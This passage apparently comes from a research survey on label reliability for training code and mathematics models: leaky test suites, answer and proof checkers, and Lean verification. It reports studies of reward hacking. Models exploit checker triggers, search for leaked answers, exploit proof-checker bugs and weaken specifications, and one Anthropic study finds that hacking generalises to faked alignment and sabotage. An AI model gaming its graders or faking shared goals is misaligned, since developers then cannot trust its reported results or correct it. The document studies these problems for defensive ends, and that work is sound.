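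Both of these experiments added artificial errors to the verdicts of existing tests. Chuyifei Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that were already in the verdicts. Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 MBPP tasks, one rewarded using the original tests (about three per task) and the other using the additional tests in MBPP+ (about 105 per task). Each version had five runs of 400 steps. Before collecting the data, Zhang preregistered the method for the main comparison and the criteria for judging its result.

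Zhang then used the stronger kind of test to grade both versions on 292 other problems from MBPP and HumanEval. The version trained with strong tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. This met the standard Zhang had set in advance, which was to accept a loss below 1.5 points. But training improved the models by less than three points in total on MBPP and less than two on HumanEval, so a loss near the top of the interval would be roughly a third of the total gain.

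The weak tests still rewarded many wrong programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the additional ones, and classified 47.57% as having real bugs. The remainder included correct programs that faulty additional tests had rejected, and programs that failed only on inputs the task didn't allow. The audit was exploratory, and the figure fell from an initial 68.84% as Zhang revised the classification rules to exclude more doubtful cases. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the failures cluster in a few tasks.

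The model did not seem to learn to exploit gaps in the tests. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Untrained models already produced most of the same wrong results. On the task with the largest persistent problem, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one program that happened to pass.

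The errors still influenced some individual updates. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed was a false positive, so all the positive advantages in those groups went to programs that failed the stronger tests.

Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models:

| Model | Rewarded false positives that were real bugs |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 47.57% |
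| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 45.37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 62.78% |

The Llama figure had the least thorough audit, so it is not good evidence that Llama was affected more. The overall loss on the held-out problems stayed within the 1.5-point limit for both models, but for Llama the interval on the MBPP problems alone extended past it. New 800-step runs of both models showed no growth in the share of groups that rewarded only false positives, though the test for Llama was too weak to rule out a moderate increase.

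Developers can find most of the weak tasks before training. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each task and calculated how many of those that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. This figure had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives during training. Repairing the 18 worst suites out of 250 would remove about half of the false positives. For models of this size, the repairs would make the training reward a more accurate measure of progress but might not produce a much better model.

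### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues used arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the right answer, so they could add particular errors to the checker and still measure the model's true accuracy. Both of their main models answered about 20% of problems correctly before training and reached the following accuracy on new problems afterward.

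| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

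Persistent false positives did much more damage than random errors, which had moderate effects. When the checker accepted approximate answers, the models learned to produce them, and by about step 50 nearly every wrong answer received the reward. Nearly all the responses in a group then had the same reward, which left the models almost nothing to learn from.

The two trigger words had different effects because of what usually accompanied them. Responses that began with "Certainly" mostly solved the problem properly, while those that mentioned "python" tended to contain code followed by an invented output, because the model had no way to run the code. Rewarding "python" also rewarded this habit, and the model stopped doing the arithmetic.

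Egashira and colleagues measure this association with what they call the conditional advantage. If $S$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that response $y$ would get from a perfect checker, then

$$C = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} A^*(y)$$

A negative value means responses with the trigger are worse than average. When the experiment was repeated with dozens of short phrases, common phrases with a negative value led to collapse, while common phrases with a positive value usually stopped progress at a lower level. For example, "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's responses and had a negative value. When the checker accepted responses containing it, the model ended up repeating its instructions, and its real reward fell to 0.02. Rare phrases with a negative value did little harm, because the model learned to solve the problems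 before it learned to use the phrase.

The initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In one test, the researchers stopped accepting approximate answers on one side of the correct value. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, but the final results were worse, probably because the remaining errors pushed the model toward answers consistently too high or too low.

Persistent false negatives were less harmful when the model had another way to earn the reward. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. But if a checker rejects every correct answer to some type of problem, the model cannot learn from those problems.

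When accuracy had leveled off but not collapsed, using a perfect checker for one training step in ten restored most of the lost progress. Preventing collapse required a perfect checker in every second step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the trigger, but with correct reasoning.

### How all these results can be true

A calculation shows why the same initial error rate can have different consequences. Suppose that 20% of a model's programs for some task are correct, 4% are wrong but pass the tests, and 76% fail. Then 5% of the wrong programs pass, so $J$ is 0.95.

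If the errors are random, any wrong program has a 5% chance of passing each time it is tested. It receives much less reward on average than a correct program, so training gradually removes it. If the errors are persistent, the same wrong programs, 4% of all programs, always pass and receive exactly as much reward as the correct ones, so training can remove only the 76% that fail. If the two passing groups grow in proportion, the model ends up with 83% correct programs and 17% wrong ones. Every remaining wrong program then passes, so $J$ has fallen from 0.95 to zero and learning stops.

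On a harder task, where the model starts with 1% correct programs, the same process ends with only about 17%. Rad and colleagues' theory allows the error rates to change over time, but their experiments kept them fixed. A single measurement of $J$ before training can therefore mislead.

Zhang's results fit the assumption of proportional growth fairly well, since the share of false positives among rewarded programs hardly changed. They come from tasks where most suites had no measurable gaps, and the training changed the models only slightly. Under those conditions, persistent errors can reward many bugs without changing the average score much.

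Collapse also requires a wrong behavior that is easy to learn and earns reward on many problems. A missing test for negative numbers helps only programs that mishandle negative numbers on that task. In the arithmetic experiments, the word "python" earned the reward on every problem, so each success made the model more likely to use it everywhere. When the word worked only half the time, the model no longer exploited it and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker.

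Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. Qwen3 8B trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached an average reward of 0.871 on real tests. A 4-billion-parameter judge wasn't good enough. With that judge, the model's reward on real tests peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's scores continued to rise. This resembles what happens when a model learns to write programs that a faulty grader scores highly, but each result comes from one run, and the experiment doesn't identify which of the judge's errors caused the decline.

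*Checking the Checkers* also concludes from 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. That evidence covers few models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained one used a Qwen model. Some Qwen models improve on old mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards carry no information. In one study, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but other model families may not tolerate noisy rewards as well as Qwen appears to.

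### Reward hacking

The false positives in Zhang's experiment came from programs that looked like ordinary attempts at the task. Reward hacking is more serious when a model passes without doing the task. Coding agents have more opportunities to do this than models that write a single function, because they can use tools and read or change files. If an agent can reach the grading system or a copy of the solution, even a thorough test suite may not measure whether it solved the problem.

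Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether leading coding models look for existing answers instead of working them out. The tasks were new, and Gui secured the environment so the answers couldn't leak. Nearly every model still tried to find them, mostly on the hardest problems. The models differed in how often they tried and how far they went. Since the attempts couldn't succeed, a score based only on passing tests would not have revealed them.

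Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut during training, in environments that leaked answers. That would explain why they looked for answers that weren't there, but observing finished models can't show what caused the behavior. One could test this directly by training copies of one model in leaking and secured environments, then comparing how often they search for answers.

Other experiments show that training can produce such habits. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which six models first learned from another model's examples, only 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of them began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without those examples, two of eight models learned to hack, and their performance leveled off. Another study found that early attempts at hacking can fail and become less common, then return and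 succeed, especially when the model has few legitimate ways to earn a reward.

The effects may also extend beyond coding. Zhang cites *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, as evidence that a model that learns to hack can become misaligned more broadly. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it in real coding environments where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also became more likely to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' goals and attempt sabotage. Ordinary safety training with chat conversations improved its behavior in similar conversations, but problems remained when it worked as an agent.

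They found three remedies that worked. Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider effects, and more varied safety training reduced them. The third remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to other kinds of misbehavior. This may be because a model learns to disregard what people want in general only when its cheating goes against instructions.

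This finding doesn't imply that every weak test suite has such effects. An unnoticed bug involves no attempt to deceive anyone, and Zhang didn't test for wider misbehavior. Developers have to deal with gaps in the tests and ways around them separately, because more test inputs can expose bugs but don't stop an agent from interfering with the grader.

In one study that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, securing the grader reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the task success rate. Another study removed inherited hacking by filtering examples by whether they actually solved the task, rather than whether they earned the reward. Automatic detectors are less dependable, especially for hacks that look like normal work.

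### An experiment that could settle the dispute

According to *Checking the Checkers*, no study has measured how errors in grading affect the training of agents on long tasks. The most useful next step would be to repeat Zhang's comparison with a large model and tasks from real software projects. One copy of the model would train with the original tests and another with repaired ones, using the same tasks and amount of computation. SWE-Gym would be a reasonable starting point, since its auditors have already identified many faulty tasks and repaired some.

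A third copy could train on the repaired tests with random errors added. For each task, these errors would initially occur as often as the natural errors in the original suite. If this copy did about as well as the one trained on the repaired tests alone, while the copy trained on the original tests fell behind, the persistence of the natural errors would be responsible for the gap. If all three did equally well, that would support the view that imperfect tests are good enough, at least for errors of that kind and frequency.

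Training would have to continue until the models improved substantially, since small differences are hard to interpret when the total gain is only two or three points. The researchers should grade new tasks with stronger tests and have experienced developers review a sample of the patches. During training, they should track how many rewarded patches are wrong and whether the same errors appear on more tasks over time. They should also record attempts to get around the grader and test the finished models for misbehavior outside coding.

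Longer tasks give an agent more chances to find a shortcut, and a more capable model may be better at recognizing one. Running the comparison on a small model with long tasks and on a large model with short tasks would help separate these two effects.

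## Whether mathematics really lacks labels of this kind

Test suites sometimes mislabel programs, but they don't need a human reader. Much of mathematics can also be labeled automatically, despite Zhang and colleagues' original claim. Answer checkers grade final results, and proof checkers verify formal proofs more thoroughly than any test suite can check a program. Proofs in ordinary language are the hardest to label automatically because they have no final answer to compare.

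### How reliable answer checkers are

Suppose that the stored answer to a problem is $(6-e^2)/(6e^2)$ and a model answers $1/e^2-1/6$. The two are equal:

$$\frac{6-e^2}{6e^2}=\frac{6}{6e^2}-\frac{e^2}{6e^2}=\frac{1}{e^2}-\frac{1}{6}$$

A checker that compares characters rejects the answer, which is a false negative, but one that computes both expressions gets about −0.0313 for each and accepts it.

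Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often such errors happen. They collected 8,000 solutions to problems from four training datasets and had GPT-4o decide whether each answer matched the stored one. GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. They also ran three popular rule-based checkers on solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average the checkers rejected 14% of the correct answers. That figure was 22% on one of the harder datasets and more than 40% on general science questions. The checkers also rejected more of the correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve problems with more complicated answers.

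Many rejections have trivial causes. *Where the Verifier Fails* describes a test of four checkers on correct answers rewritten in ways that can't change their value, so every rejection is an error. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one checker, spaces and punctuation, such as a period after the answer, caused 93% of the errors. Models don't write all these variants equally often, so the rates don't predict how many real answers a checker will reject, but errors of this kind are easy to fix.

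The same tests exposed a systematic false positive in one checker. It accepts any answer within one part in ten thousand of the stored one, so it accepts 10,001 when the stored answer is 10,000. In the tests, it accepted every answer that was off by one when the stored number was 10,000 or more, and none when the stored number was smaller.

Language models can recognize equivalent answers that rules miss, but they also accept more wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* cites these measurements on MATH-500:

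| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |

$J$ is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, as in the previous section. Both values are well above zero, so a model could learn from either checker if the errors were random. Huang and colleagues found that the errors may not be random. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to judge answers and used it to check any answer the rules rejected. After about 450 updates, the reward rose sharply while the true accuracy fell. The model being trained had learned to produce answers that the checker wrongly accepted, such as a single "{" or a long run of gibberish.

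The same small model without the extra training was a better checker in practice. Consulting it raised the average score on six benchmarks from 55.0% with rules alone to 57.3%, although it also accepted many nonsense answers in separate tests. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model they were training was too weak to find such answers. A checker that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning was much harder to fool.

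Rule-based checkers work worst when answers are long or varied. *General-Reasoner* (2025) compares two checkers on questions from many subjects. Of the answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash judged correct, a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2%, while a model trained to check answers accepted 78.7%. Lists and text answers caused the most trouble. Training experiments in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also show that a strong model-based checker matters most when answers are hard to verify.

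Mathematics problems with short numerical answers therefore have final-answer labels about as automatic as test results. The rules that check these answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, which is less harmful than accepting wrong programs, as small test suites tend to do.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer checker can judge every answer correctly and still reward bad reasoning, as Uesato and colleagues' early results showed. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports a recent example from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. A verification system had certified 105 solutions to 47 of the questions. A GPT-family model then audited the reasoning without seeing the answer key and rejected 25 of the 105 solutions (24%) even though their answers were right. No person checked these rejections, and the auditor saw solutions with some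 intermediate information left out, so some of the rejected reasoning may be sound. GPQA is also multiple-choice, which makes it easier to reach a right answer by accident.

Any such rate depends on what counts as wrong reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), annotators treat a missing essential step as an error but may ignore small mistakes that don't affect the answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) uses nearly the opposite rules, accepting a missing derivation but counting any false statement as an error, even if the solution later corrects it. A solution that states that 7 × 8 is 54 but then continues with 56 would be faulty under the second set of rules and could be acceptable under the first. A solution that jumps straight to the answer could get the opposite verdicts.

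Human checks may also miss the hardest cases. Annotators for *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reviewed 680 solutions to 170 contest-style problems and were told to discard any that were beyond their expertise. Errors in those solutions would not appear in the results.

A wrong program that passes its tests resembles a right answer reached by wrong reasoning, but the two affect users differently. The program will return a wrong result when someone gives it an input that the tests missed, whereas the person who asked a mathematics question already has the correct answer and may not care how the model found it. During training, the two errors are more alike, because the model is rewarded in both cases for a method that can fail on other problems.

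Developers could make answer checking more like testing by posing the same problem with several sets of numbers. However, a model solves each version separately and may use a good method on one and a bad method on another. A program applies the same method to every input, so each additional test is evidence about that method.

### Proofs in ordinary language

If the task is to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, valid and invalid solutions all end with the same statement, so a grader has to read the argument.

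People check mathematical reasoning slowly and make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites an estimate that about 20% of the human step labels in PRM800K are wrong, even though the labeled solutions were to school-level contest problems. Research mathematics is harder to check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them accompanied by code in Lean, a language for formal proofs. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on interpreting such code, a sign error later led to the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code.

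Language models can grade proofs more cheaply, but they become less reliable when the solutions come from strong models or the problems are hard. *Checking the Checkers* tested a grader that judged solutions without a stored answer. The grader caught 68% of the wrong solutions from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. It also rejected 49% of the correct solutions to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

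Agreement between graders can give false confidence. Researchers often measure it with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two graders agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If each grader accepts a random 95% of solutions, they agree on $0.95^2+0.05^2$, or 90.5%, of the cases. That looks impressive, but $p_e$ is also 0.905, so $\kappa$ is zero. This is close to what happened when pairs of open-weight models audited the 105 GPQA solutions in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* They accepted most of the solutions, but with a $\kappa$ near zero, so there was little sign that they were detecting the same flaws.

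Adding more graders helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, nine leading models together were equivalent to about two independent votes. Training a model against a grader can also teach it to word its steps in ways that raise its score. When researchers trained a model on a PRM's scores and then rephrased its solutions, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared.

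Ordinary proofs therefore come closest to what Zhang and colleagues described. A person or a model must read them to produce final labels or step labels, and the labels get worse as the proofs get harder.

### How a proof checker labels each step

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Because of the number of steps involved, a computer normally does the checking. The following Lean code proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

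```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b m n : Nat)
    (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha]
  rw [hb]
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

The first three lines are the statement. They assume that $a$ is twice some whole number $m$ and $b$ is twice some whole number $n$, and they assert that $a+b$ is twice $m+n$. The last three lines are the proof. Each `rw` command rewrites the goal using an assumption or a theorem that Lean already knows:

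| Step | What it does | What remains to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | $a+b=2(m+n)$ |
| `rw [ha]` | Replaces $a$ with $2m$ | $2m+b=2(m+n)$ |
| `rw [hb]` | Replaces $b$ with $2n$ | $2m+2n=2(m+n)$ |
| `rw [Nat.mul_add]` | Multiplies out the right side | Nothing |

If a model had written `rw [Nat.mul_assoc]` on the last line, Lean would have reported an error there, because that theorem regroups a product of three numbers and the goal contains no such product. A model can also stop partway and write `sorry` to mark the gap, and Lean will check everything before it and warn that the proof is incomplete. Lean can therefore give useful feedback on the beginning of a proof, whereas a partial program usually fails every test whether or not it is on the right track.

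That verdict shows that a step is valid, but not that the proof can be completed from there. Suppose the goal is to prove that 7 is even or odd. The command `left` commits the proof to the first alternative. Lean accepts it because proving that 7 is even would be enough, but nobody can finish that proof. To predict whether a partial proof can succeed, researchers still need something like Monte Carlo labels. These would at least rest on final verdicts from a proof checker, which doesn't rely on test cases that could miss an error.

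Step errors and final verdicts come from different parts of Lean. The front end carries out the commands and builds a detailed proof, which a small program called the kernel then checks. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's trustworthiness depends on the kernel. If the front end builds a bad proof, the kernel should reject it.

This matters when a model is rewarded for proofs. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe a bug in earlier versions of Lean that let one command report success for a theorem that had never passed the normal kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any such loophole that increases their reward. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean bugs unless someone asked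 it to. Both can be true, because a model can stumble on a bug that raises its reward without looking for one.

In 2026 AI systems became good at finding bugs in the kernel and in other proof checkers. One defense is to run several independently written checkers on the same proof. Breitner also built con-leche, a checker formally proven never to accept a false statement.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

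The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read in a reasonable time. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day.

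Only one part of the certification required mathematical judgment, which was confirming that the Lean statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. The statement belonged to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had already checked it carefully. Everything else was mechanical. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly, and several proof checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof.

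*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files and that a second kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations, including definitions and theorems, on which the main results depend. Each declaration has its own verdict, so the proof has more than a million intermediate labels. On November 25 a group at Anthropic posted a version with about 76,000 lines, which passed six kernels.

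The proof had a reliable final label before mathematicians could explain why it worked. Rubinstein has written a guide to the proof with the help of AI. The second draft has 265 pages and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen claims that the guide doesn't yet prove in ordinary mathematical language.

### Mechanical checks for ordinary reasoning

Language models usually reason in ordinary language, and researchers have tried to check this reasoning mechanically too. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, trained a PRM that analyzes each step in words, writes a short Python program to check it, and receives the program's output before giving a verdict. They took the training problems from MATH and labeled and filtered the steps much as Gan and colleagues did for bug-finding tests, but counted a step as good if it kept at least 80% of the estimated chance of success, instead of 90%.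 The filtering removed about half of the solutions and left 23,000 examples.

The following F1 scores on ProcessBench are for 7-billion-parameter versions. Each score combines eight judgments per step where the model writes out an analysis or code.

| What the PRM uses | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Neither written analysis nor code | 60.0 |
| Code, without running it | 61.5 |
| Code and its results | 66.5 |
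| Written analysis | 79.3 |
| Written analysis and code, without running it | 79.9 |
| Written analysis, code and its results | 80.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from having the PRM write an analysis before it gives a verdict. Running the code adds five points without that analysis and less than one point with it.

Code can check calculations well, but many mistakes in mathematics are in the reasons for a step. If a pupil strikes out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, a program that compares the two fractions will find them equal, even though the method is invalid. To test the method on other fractions, the PRM would first have to identify it.

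Formal proof can also replace a stored answer. *Checking the Checkers* describes a system that has a model answer each problem several times and uses the most common answer as the label only if it can translate that answer into Lean and prove it. Averaged over nine benchmarks, training on these labels worked about as well as training on the true answers (35.40 compared with 35.56 for one model). The Lean check had a precision of 84.5%, so roughly one in six of the answers it approved was wrong, which can happen when the translation changes the problem.

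### What translation costs and where it goes wrong

The strongest practical objection to formal proof used to be the work of translating ordinary proofs into formal ones. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and was 500,000 lines long. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

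Checking can still take a lot of computing power. The Xena post reports that the author's own computer ran out of memory compiling the Fermat proof, which did compile on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Much reasoning also has no formal version, because it concerns an estimate, a diagnosis or a choice of model whose assumptions nobody has stated precisely.

Even a cheap translation can be wrong. Xena gives an example of a faulty Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. In ordinary notation it reads

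$$\text{for all } a,b,c,n\in\mathbb{N} \text{ with } n\ge 3,\quad a^n+b^n\ne c^n$$

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so $a=b=c=0$ is a counterexample to the statement, and Lean will reject every attempted proof, however good the underlying mathematics. Test suites cause the same kind of false negative when they require something the task never mentioned.

A translation can also make a theorem too easy to prove. If the translated assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a Lean statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. A judge considered its translation back into ordinary language faithful, but a later review of the proof found that two of the statement's assumptions couldn't both be true. The researchers now check for this mechanically by replacing the conclusion with an arbitrary one and seeing whether the proof still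 compiles. If it does, the proof never used the conclusion, and contradictory assumptions are the most likely cause.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such faults in about 10,000 problems from five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants. Their software raised 4,833 warnings, and for 398 of them it proved that something was wrong. Many problems appear in several variants and a warning may be harmless, so these figures aren't error rates. Some faults come from Lean's conventions for arithmetic. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0 in Lean, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning. Other faults were already in the original problem.

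Research papers have similar problems. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily assume so. Errors can also enter when a formal proof assumes published results without proving them in Lean. For *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), researchers had a GPT-6 Astra agent search for errors in the assumptions behind their formal proof. It found two. One Lean statement didn't match its published source, and another matched its source, but the source was wrong. The researchers fixed both, then began to prove the assumed results in Lean.

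A theorem's statement is often much shorter than its proof, so people can concentrate on checking the statement. This worked very well for the Riemann hypothesis. Checking the statement is harder for the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom's AI has also proved in Lean, because about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the statement means. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

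### Proving that programs are correct

Programs can have formal specifications too. For a list $L$ with at least two different numbers, the correct result $r$ of `second_largest` is the only number that meets these three conditions:

$$r\in L,\qquad \exists x\in L:\; x>r,\qquad \forall x,y\in L:\;(x>r \text{ and } y>r)\Rightarrow x=y$$

In words, $r$ is in the list, the list contains something larger, and everything larger is the same number. A verifier would reject the program that sorts the list and takes the next-to-last item, because it returns 5 for [5, 5, 3] and nothing in the list is larger than 5. It would also reject the later version that starts both values at 0, because that version returns 0 for [-1, -2, -3] and 0 isn't in the list. The verifier would catch both errors even if nobody had thought of duplicates or negative numbers.

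But someone has to write the specification correctly. Without the second condition, the largest number would also be acceptable, and the original faulty program would meet the specification for every list. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified code generation in Lean, identifies 81 flawed reference specifications. When three AI systems tried to prove programs correct against the references, each made only 39 to 44 reports of a faulty specification. Comparing specifications with each other exposed most of the flaws.

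A model rewarded by a verifier may also change the problem it has to solve. It could assume that all numbers in the list are different, which would make the faulty sorting program correct. It could also use a command that makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes an audit that blocks both shortcuts before the system calculates the reward. A model may add claims inside the program to help the proof, but not conditions on the input. Using an unproved claim earns less than submitting nothing. In training runs with a 35-billion-parameter model, violations fell to almost zero on two tasks and to 0.4% of submissions on a third.

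Formal verification would give code the same kind of label that a formal proof gives mathematics, but few programming tasks come with a formal specification, just as few mathematics problems come with a statement in Lean.

### Where the labels are reliable

The following table compares the labels for five kinds of work in code and mathematics.

| Work | Final label | Step label | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
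| Contest program | Result of a hidden test suite | Estimate from sampled completions | A wrong program passes because the suite lacks the right input |
| Change to a software project | Result of the project's tests | Seldom available, and estimates depend on the same tests | The tests reject a valid change or miss damage elsewhere |
| Mathematical answer | Comparison with a stored answer | Human judgment or an estimate from sampled completions | The checker rejects an equivalent answer, or accepts a right answer from bad reasoning |
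| Proof in ordinary language | Judgment of a person or a model | Judgment of a person or a model | The grader overlooks a gap or rejects a sound argument |
| Formal proof | Verdict of a proof checker | Verdict of a proof checker on validity, but only an estimate of progress | The formal statement doesn't match the intended problem |

Both code and mathematics include some tasks with reliable labels and some without. Reliable labels require a mechanical checker and a specification that faithfully expresses the task. A contest program with a thorough test suite comes close to having both, as does a problem with a short numerical answer if only the answer matters. Formal proofs of carefully vetted statements have the strongest labels. Changes to software projects have a mechanical checker but often lack a faithful specification. Proofs in ordinary language usually have a clear statement to prove,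 but no machine can reliably check the argument.
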